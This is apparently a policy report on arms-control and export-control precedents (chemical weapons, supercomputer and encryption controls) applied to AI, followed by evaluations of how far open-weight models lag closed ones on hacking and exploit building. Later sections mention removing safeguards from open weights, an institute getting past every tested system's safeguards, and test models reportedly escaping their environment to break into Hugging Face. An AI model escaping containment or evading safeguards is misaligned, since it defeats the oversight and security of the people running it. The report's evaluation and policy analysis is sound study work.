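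Russia's representative replied that toxins fall under the biological treaty, so the OPCW should not discuss them, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). This argument is weak, because Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin". Accepting it would also have moved the case to a treaty with no inspectors. TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results* (2026) reports that the representative then suggested someone had added the toxin to the samples while they were in the West.

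The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban based on purpose may achieve little on its own. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as a U.S. government analysis puts it. This wording is as broad as Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the biological treaty has no comparable system of declarations and inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

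Intent is hard to prove from the substance alone. Scientists once hoped to turn epibatidine into a painkiller, so research on it could have been lawful. Radio Svoboda reported that the EU imposed sanctions in July 2026 on six Russians, including four scientists it accused of helping to develop epibatidine as a weapon by studying it and publishing papers. Published papers are weak evidence of intent, because medical researchers publish too. The quantity of a poison can show that a government is arming its soldiers, but it doesn't help in a case like this, because an assassin needs very little.

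The legality of riot control agents, such as tear gas, depends even more on context. By definition, they are chemicals not listed in any schedule. Police may use them, but Article I, in the copy hosted by the US non-profit NTI, forbids their use "as a method of warfare". Ukraine published a national investigation in November 2026 that found Russia using them on the battlefield. Britain's statement that month, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, endorsed this finding and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Investigators had to find out who released the gas and in what circumstances to establish a breach, because the chemical itself could have been legal.

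The Convention binds states, so governments need national laws to prosecute individuals. India's law, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, copies the Article II definition almost word for word, so it covers new poisons without amendment. The schedules need more upkeep, and Australia had to change its regulations to match the new entries, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. The change cost Australian companies nothing, because officials found that none had ever been interested in the chemicals. Novichoks are therefore easy to list, unlike chlorine, which many companies use.

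Detection also costs money. In October 2026, the OPCW was considering a network of laboratories for identifying toxins. A month later, its head asked every division to pause operations from 1 December because member states still owed about a quarter of the year's budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### What "permitted purposes" would mean for AI

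In its November 2026 statement, Britain described AI as something that could help inspectors but could also change the chemical threat. The Convention already covers part of that threat, since it bans developing a chemical weapon whatever software someone uses. The EU AI Act similarly bans a few practices, such as social scoring, without listing particular models.

A general purpose criterion for AI models would go further, making it illegal to develop or hold any model for a harmful function, such as attacking a hospital's computers, unless the holder had a permitted purpose. Lawmakers would then have to decide which purposes to permit, and the categories in Article II do not transfer easily to AI.

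Peaceful purposes would include almost everything people do with a general-purpose model, and probably publishing its weights. A developer who releases weights normally expects people to use them lawfully, so the release would be legal even if some of the people who downloaded them planned to misuse them. The ban would apply to those people individually, after they had the weights.

Protective purposes would have to include searching for software flaws to repair them, which takes much the same ability as searching for flaws to exploit. The Convention handles the chemical equivalent by letting states keep small amounts of nerve agent at declared sites. Governments could similarly let declared laboratories work with models that have no safeguards, but this would do little about open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

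Military purposes would be the hardest to agree on. The Convention requires armed forces to give up toxic chemicals as a method of warfare. Many governments use hacking for espionage and war and would insist on continuing. If the rule exempted them, it would mostly apply to criminals, whom hacking laws already cover.

The condition on quantity has no good counterpart for AI models, since one copy of a model's weights can be used in any number of attacks. Investigators would need other evidence of purpose, such as the choice of training data. Like the "specially designed" test in export control, such evidence might catch someone who had built a specialised attack model, but would rarely help against someone who had downloaded a general one.

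## Export controls on computers and encryption

Unlike treaties, export controls target buyers who never agreed to them, as Smith and Udis (2001) point out in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, so those buyers have every reason to look for a substitute. Export controls also cost the exporting country more, because a government loses money when it blocks a sale but saves money when it gives up a weapon. The closest precedents for controls on AI chips and AI models are the restrictions the United States placed on exports of fast computers and strong encryption software in the 1990s.

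### A threshold that kept moving

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to control their export together. At first they worked from a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the names with a performance threshold, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the US government commissioned. They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a computer's hardware without running any software on it.

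The table shows the threshold up to 2002. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two rows are general definitions of a supercomputer. From 1996, the figure is the score above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
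|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the threshold doubled about every 13 months as officials tried to keep ordinary computers off the list, but they often fell behind. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee complained that the company's desktop workstations now counted as supercomputers. From 1999 the government promised a review every six months (Federal Register, 2000). By 2004, a new desktop computer scored at least 30 times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

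### Linking ordinary machines

The threshold also applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around it by linking many ordinary computers into a "cluster" and sharing the work among them. Frequent updates to the threshold could not solve this problem.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters scoring up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the threshold was 28,000. The fastest mass-market chips scored between 3,000 and 4,000 that August, so the combined scores of eight could reach the threshold. GAO called the control system ineffective. In *H200*, an essay on AI chip controls, Lewis also lists clustering among the threshold's main difficulties, with the constant need for updates.

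Clusters were an inferior substitute for some purposes. Staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. Goodman and colleagues estimated that clusters could adequately handle about two-thirds of the military research programmes they examined. Clusters were poor at problems whose parts constantly depend on each other, and were too bulky for an aircraft that had to process radar images in flight.

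India went further and built its own supercomputers. It had bought an American Cray machine for its weather bureau in 1986, but the export conditions kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, annoyed by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, combined Western chips already on the open market. Their Param 8600 appeared in 1992. Buyers in Canada, Germany and Britain later installed Param machines.

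Some buyers still wanted the controlled machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the illegal export of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in the case and paid an $8.5 million fine. The laboratory presumably did not consider a cluster an adequate substitute.

### Two bounds for a threshold

Goodman and colleagues wanted to set the threshold by a method that others could check and repeat. They started from three premises: some important military problems need fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers. They derived a lower and an upper bound for the threshold from these premises.

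The lower bound is the level of performance that governments can no longer control. It is set by the most powerful computer that countries of concern already have or the most powerful one that companies sell too widely for anyone to track, whichever performs better. Small, cheap computers sold through dealers are the hardest to track. Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments would lose control of a model about two years after it went on sale.

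The upper bound is the lowest performance needed by any dangerous application that still lies above the lower bound. To find it, the researchers asked people who worked on such applications to name the least powerful computer they could manage with. The performance needed for a given problem tends to fall over time because programmers find more efficient methods.

The lower bound is the level of computing performance that buyers can get despite export controls, so a threshold set below it obstructs trade without keeping computers from anyone. A threshold above the upper bound exempts computers from control even though a dangerous application needs them. If the lower bound rises above what every such application needs, no threshold is defensible.

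In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for a useful threshold at about 4,200 MTOPS. Above it, they found one cluster of military applications starting at 7,000 and another at 10,000. A threshold of 3,000 would have been pointless, since a buyer could get a 4,000-MTOPS machine regardless. A threshold of 9,000 would have removed controls on the computers needed to develop underwater acoustic sensors and to process some radar images. Any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 was defensible, but one near the upper end would interfere with less trade and last longer.

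| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next cluster of applications | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200–7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 4,800–7,000 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 7,600–10,000 |
| By 2000 (forecast) | over 16,000 | neither of these two | depends on a few very demanding applications |

The control was weaker in 1997 than in 1995, even though the range was nearly as wide, because most of the first cluster had dropped out of it. Most of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study's data had dropped out of the range long before, since they needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding very important applications that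 countries of concern would probably pursue and that a control could still hold back.

### What GAO thought of the method

The government followed the 1995 study when it set the 1996 threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS. It set the threshold for military buyers in the same countries at 2,000, and officials could not explain to GAO why this was well below the level described in the study as uncontrollable. One possible defence is that a low threshold makes exporters ask questions about suspicious customers, even if those customers can eventually buy elsewhere.

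GAO's main criticism in 1998 was that Goodman and colleagues had not shown that computers below the lower bound were really uncontrollable. They had not estimated what tracking the machines would cost, and they suggested that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units sold. The objection is fair, because "uncontrollable" partly means that a government is unwilling to pay for control. Their lower bound also depended on the assumption that machines became untrackable after two years, and it would have risen sooner if that period were one year.

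The upper bound had a bigger gap because the applications and their requirements were American, and nobody knew which countries could do the same work or what computers they would need. In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer said they had asked US security agencies and received few answers. In 2000 GAO complained that the president's latest report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below the new threshold.

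The Department of Energy studied one use, nuclear weapons design, and found that the need for faster computers depended on the country. Personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's simple first weapons. China stood to gain the most from faster machines, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. After their 1998 tests, India and Pakistan could make better use of computers scoring 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had data to put into their simulations. Test data was a complement to fast computers, which were of limited use without it.

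### The two bounds for AI models

For AI models, the lower bound would be the ability of the best model that a restricted actor can already get or build. For most people, this is the strongest open-weight model. For a country with its own advanced laboratories, it may be a closed model developed domestically. The upper bound would be the lowest ability at which a model seriously helps with a particular harmful function.

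Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on breaking into computer networks. The best open-weight model scores 40, and the testers judge that a criminal group would get serious help from a model scoring 60. A threshold of 50 is then defensible because it lies between the two scores. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, the lower bound rises above the upper one, and no threshold for that function is defensible. Goodman and colleagues could forecast their lower bound a year or two ahead from computer sales, but the lower bound for AI can jump in a day.

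Judging by a government assessment described in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the best closed models seemed to be ahead of an open-weight model in mid-2026, at least on some cyber tasks. Each harmful function needs its own test to establish whether the closed models can perform it and the open-weight model cannot.

Entry 4E091, the abandoned US control on model weights, had a rough lower bound in its exemption tied to the best published model. It had no upper bound, because nothing in the entry linked 10^26 operations to a harmful function that became possible at that level.

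### Limits on the length of a key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. If a computer could try every 40-bit key in one second, it would take about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key, and about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

Before 1996, US rules treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they submitted plans to build in "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the key. This was a small concession, because 56-bit keys were weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation,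 a US civil liberties group, built a machine that found one in less than three days.

Foreign companies could sell encryption with longer keys than American companies could export. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries at the end of 1997. They judged that foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

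Of the 805 products on the list, Hoffman and colleagues identified only 167, about a fifth, that used strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits, although they called this a minimum. People often cite the full figure as though every product were a good substitute. Hoffman's team found products mainly by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, so they relied a good deal on what makers advertised. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The count is still good evidence that a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad.

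According to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, the German company Brokat built a business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers at the time. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies lost sales of much more than encryption.

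Software could also leave the country without being sold. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules restricted source code, the human-readable form of a program, on a disk or online but not in a printed book. Supporters therefore exported a later version of PGP as books and scanned the pages in Europe. Other programmers argued in court that the rules violated their freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reviews these cases.

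The government gave up most of the limits on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export most encryption products, whatever the key length, after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they told the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists what remained: review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. (The bureau became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.)

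### Whether the encryption controls failed

The usual account is that foreign products and free source code made export controls on encryption futile. Another reading is that the controls worked for most of a decade by delaying the routine use of strong encryption among people who were not trying to evade them.

Most computer users relied on whatever encryption came with their browser or e-mail program. These programs were often American, and the versions sold abroad had weak encryption. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), published by GILC, which campaigned against the controls, calls them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. GILC had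 a reason to exaggerate the damage, but its claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that the controls made no difference.

Nobody measured how much export controls delayed the widespread use of encryption. Some of the delay had other causes, since early encryption programs were hard to use and many people saw no need for them. But the view that the controls caused delay explains why so much traffic stayed easy to read when strong encryption was available for free, which a count of products cannot explain. The delay was probably close to zero for a careful criminal or a foreign army, but it may have lasted years for ordinary users.

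Such a delay is worth having only if it affects the people officials are worried about. An intelligence agency that collects traffic in bulk gains from weak encryption everywhere. The same weakness exposed banks and their customers to thieves, and it remained after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using it.

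### The foreign availability test

Opponents of the encryption controls wanted to allow exports of strong American encryption as soon as a foreign product matched its strength. A 1999 Senate bill would have done this, but Congress did not pass it. US export regulations already contained a more demanding test, called foreign availability, which has four elements. The table applies them to computers, using GAO's 1998 findings, and to encryption, using the work of Hoffman and colleagues.

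| Element | What officials must find | Computers above 2,000 MTOPS, 1998 | Strong encryption, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-US source | Someone outside US jurisdiction supplies the item | Yes: companies in Japan, Germany and Britain | Yes: at least 167 products |
| Available in fact | The buyer's country makes it or can get it from another country | Mostly no: all three governments had similar controls | Often yes, though the main producing countries had some controls |
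| Comparable quality | It is similar in function, technical approach, performance and service life | Yes: Japanese machines competed with the best American ones | Yes, on average |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | No sign of this | Yes: users can copy software freely |

If an item meets all four criteria, officials normally remove the control or approve the licence. The president can keep the control for national security reasons while trying to persuade the other supplier's government to adopt one too.

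GAO concluded in 1998 that countries such as China and Russia could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources. Two years later it concluded that they could get far more computing power than the threshold allowed. Both conclusions can be right, because the test is whether a foreign supplier offers a single similar item, and the substitute was a group of ordinary computers, many with American chips.

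The test would have been little help to Anthropic in June 2026 because GPT-5.5, the rival model Anthropic named, is American and so does not count as a foreign source. Another American model can make a control useless as easily as a foreign one can, unless officials also restrict that model.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 takes a wider view. It tells officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain other controls do not already cover. In doing so they must consider three things:

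- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

These criteria suit AI better, because they let officials consider substitutes that are late, partial or still in development. Officials can also consider whether a control would push other countries to develop their own substitutes. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each criterion, and a finding that foreign laboratories have nearly caught up does not oblige officials to do anything. The Act requires the government to propose new controls to the relevant international group of exporting countries. If the group has not adopted a control after three years, officials can decide whether to continue it without the group.

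### Australia's electronic warfare equipment

Officials applying the 2018 criteria have to predict how other countries will respond, but they have few well-documented cases to draw on. In *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, Hall and Wylie (2010) studied a case in which a close ally was denied exports.

Australia wanted electronic equipment to protect its fighter aircraft, for instance by detecting and confusing the radar that guides an enemy's missiles. The United States refused access to the relevant technology, so Australia spent many years developing its own, with some success. The United States eventually granted access, and in 2009 Australia abandoned its own development work for fast jets.

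Hall and Wylie say it is still debated whether the Australian programme made the United States give way. A supplier loses less by sharing a technology once the buyer can nearly make it, and Hall and Wylie think such programmes may put suppliers under pressure that nothing else would. If that happened here, the programme was worthwhile even though Australia stopped it. But the United States might have changed its mind for other reasons, such as wanting an ally's aircraft to survive in a shared war. In that case, Australia worked for years on equipment it could have had by waiting. Hall and Wylie warn against drawing much from a single case.

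Hall and Wylie are more confident about the cost of making a substitute. Economic models of arms exports often use research spending as a stand-in for innovation, which assumes that a country that spends enough will get the weapon. Hall and Wylie object that research is slow and may fail, so both the country imposing a control and the country facing it can misjudge how well it is working. They advise governments to be wary of committing large budgets to copying a technology they have been denied. A government that expects the denial to be permanent has less choice, and Australia's experience is a poor guide to what it would do.

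## Measurements and experiments comparing restricted AI with its alternatives

A government that refuses to sell military equipment to a country may wait years to learn whether that country has built its own. It can find out much sooner how good an open-weight AI model is, by downloading and testing it. Most public comparisons so far concern hacking, partly because a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

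### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of this kind. Testers gave 70 short hacking tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of the tasks, and only eight required an expert with ten years or more of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

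The testers also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

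The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. About 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if some get much further than the average.

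AISI listed several reasons for caution. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They also warned against applying the results to anything other than hacking.

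Other estimates are roughly similar but vary with the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on a general index of ability.

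Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by choosing a benchmark score and comparing when each type first reached it. *How far behind are open models?* reports that, by this method, DeepSeek's R1 arrived 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The method can overstate the lag because the first model to reach a score has often had some luck, and benchmark organisers usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early result.

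### What a lag in months leaves out

An open model's lag in months doesn't show how much better the best closed models are. GLM-5.2 was four months behind because it matched the closed models of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, but GLM-5.2's lag would have been four months even without them.

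In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against the best closed models of the day. Moonshot was due to publish the weights shortly afterwards. One part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The table also draws on the fuller scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

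| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited all the way to running the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, so Kimi K3 scored more than two-fifths as much as the leaders without once achieving the result an attacker would want most. A buyer who looked only at the score would badly overestimate the substitute. With only 41 flaws tested, though, zero successes is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

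On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. Irregular, a security research company, similarly found in separate tests that Kimi K3 knew enough about hacking but was less reliable than the best closed models over long operations (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

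An attacker who can retry freely can make up for some unreliability by paying for more attempts. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, seven attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90 percent chance. A model that succeeds seven times in ten passes 90 percent with two attempts. But a real company might notice the failures and shut the attacker out. Also, one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate.

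Averaging across subjects can hide a gap too. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 covered mathematics, science, programming and hacking.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
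| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Across these five tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 58, about three-quarters of Mythos Preview's 79. On exploits alone, GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview. The mathematics test could hardly show a difference because both models got nearly everything right.

Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks, perhaps because open-weight models fall furthest behind on the longest and hardest tasks, whatever the subject. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. The US government has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few good attacks to learn from. This is possible, but the first explanation is simpler and also fits GLM-5.2, which shows a similar pattern and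 was just as far behind at rewriting ordinary programs, a task no safeguard blocks.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag represents. AISI measures a model's hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, in human working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model four months ahead can do tasks 1.4 times as long at the slower rate and 1.8 times as long at the faster one. The difference in ability could therefore grow even if the lag in months shrank.

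### Why testers switched the safeguards off

Companies protect closed models mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by running separate systems that monitor their use and block some requests. CAISI and AISI compared Kimi K3 with American models that had the separate systems switched off. They wanted to measure the most each model could do, and they couldn't measure that on requests that were blocked.

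This is the right comparison for a control on weights, because a thief with a copy could run the model without the company's blocking systems. The difference between 20 exploits and none is therefore a fair estimate of the capability that securing the weights denied would-be thieves in July 2026.

Tests run with safeguards off overstate what attackers lose when a government cuts foreign customers off from a public model. Those customers had only the version with safeguards, and an attacker among them may have got more use from a weaker model that complied than from a stronger one that refused. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with ten exploit-building tasks, and it refused none of them. It did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but someone running the weights on their own machines can remove those refusals.

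They overstate it by less than the whole difference, because safeguards on closed models are imperfect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although some took far more expert effort than others.

Safeguards can also lead defenders to use a substitute. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in examining the attack, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to Aspen Digital.

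### Results since August 2026

Kimi K3's result on the hardest part of ExploitBench was soon out of date. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of six could easily be chance.

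These success rates of 12 and 14 percent are far below the July leaders' 20 out of 41 (49 percent). Those leaders may have been much better than Mythos Preview, or the two teams may have set up the test differently. Either way, GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model from April, and closed models had improved since then.

Testers again disagreed about the lag. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a US government estimate of about four months. Barry combined results from several benchmarks for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a longer lag for the same model. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set of tests.

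Some of these scores may reflect memory as much as skill. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs. Code that the model remembered from training played a part in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the remembered code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't clearly favour open or closed models in a comparison. It suggests that both would do worse on private code they had never seen.

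Defenders had some time to prepare in the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Repairs were slower. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, but the maintainers had fixed only 75 by 22 May, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In the delay model described earlier, a delay has very little benefit if nobody repairs flaws during it.

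A software fix protects users only after they install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

A developer can also deliberately make its model a worse substitute. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than Kimi K3. The filtering therefore reduced what the new model could add to attackers' existing capabilities but left those capabilities intact.

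Closed models advanced further in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with much stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and slightly less capable model, failed every time. The newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

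The test was easier in some ways than a real company's network would be. No human defenders were watching, AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The published results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how far GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would get.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos Preview

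The best open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared models by the hardware they need, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On a general index, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points, the best one that fits on a single server by 10, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip by 23.

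A lone amateur who wants the four-month-old substitute must therefore rent computing power or pay a company to run the model, and either provider could in principle notice misuse and cut them off. A government or a well-funded criminal group can avoid this by buying the hardware, so the published weights are a nearly complete substitute for them and a much poorer one for the amateur.

Small models may still be able to do part of the work of finding software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it highlighted serious flaws, some decades old, that the model had found in widely used software. That month Aisle, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested whether small, cheap models could find them too. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the company says it gave eight models the section of code that contained one of the best-known flaws. All eight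 detected it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

Aspen Digital notes that the security researcher Niels Provos also reproduced some of the Mythos findings. He used Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were closed models but already on general sale. He ran them with a "harness", which is software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work.

There are good reasons to doubt that these tests prove the restriction on Mythos Preview was pointless. Aisle showed the models where to look, whereas Mythos Preview had to search through whole programs. A model that called every piece of code faulty would also have passed, so false alarms matter as much as hits. Sorting real flaws from false or minor ones is a lot of work even with a strong model. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects produced about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 turned out to be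 real and serious.

The biggest objection is that an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and Aisle's tests provide little evidence about how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI collected about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

Aisle answers the first objection by arguing that the system around a model matters more than the model itself and can do the searching. The company reports that its own system has matched or beaten Mythos Preview on some open-source programs, so by April 2026 a skilled team could probably find many serious flaws without Mythos Preview. Until GLM-5.3 appeared, the restriction probably had a real effect on anyone who lacked such a team or needed working exploits.

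Permitted models used together can also recover some restricted ability. Lebovic (2026) found this for open-weight models in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*.

### Marginal risk and uplift trials

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that most research on the dangers of open-weight models had not measured marginal risk, because researchers had not compared the models with web searches or other existing tools.

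If a person has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with existing tools and a 12 percent chance with those tools plus a new model, the model's marginal risk for that person is two percentage points. Withholding the model could lower the person's chance of success by at most that amount.

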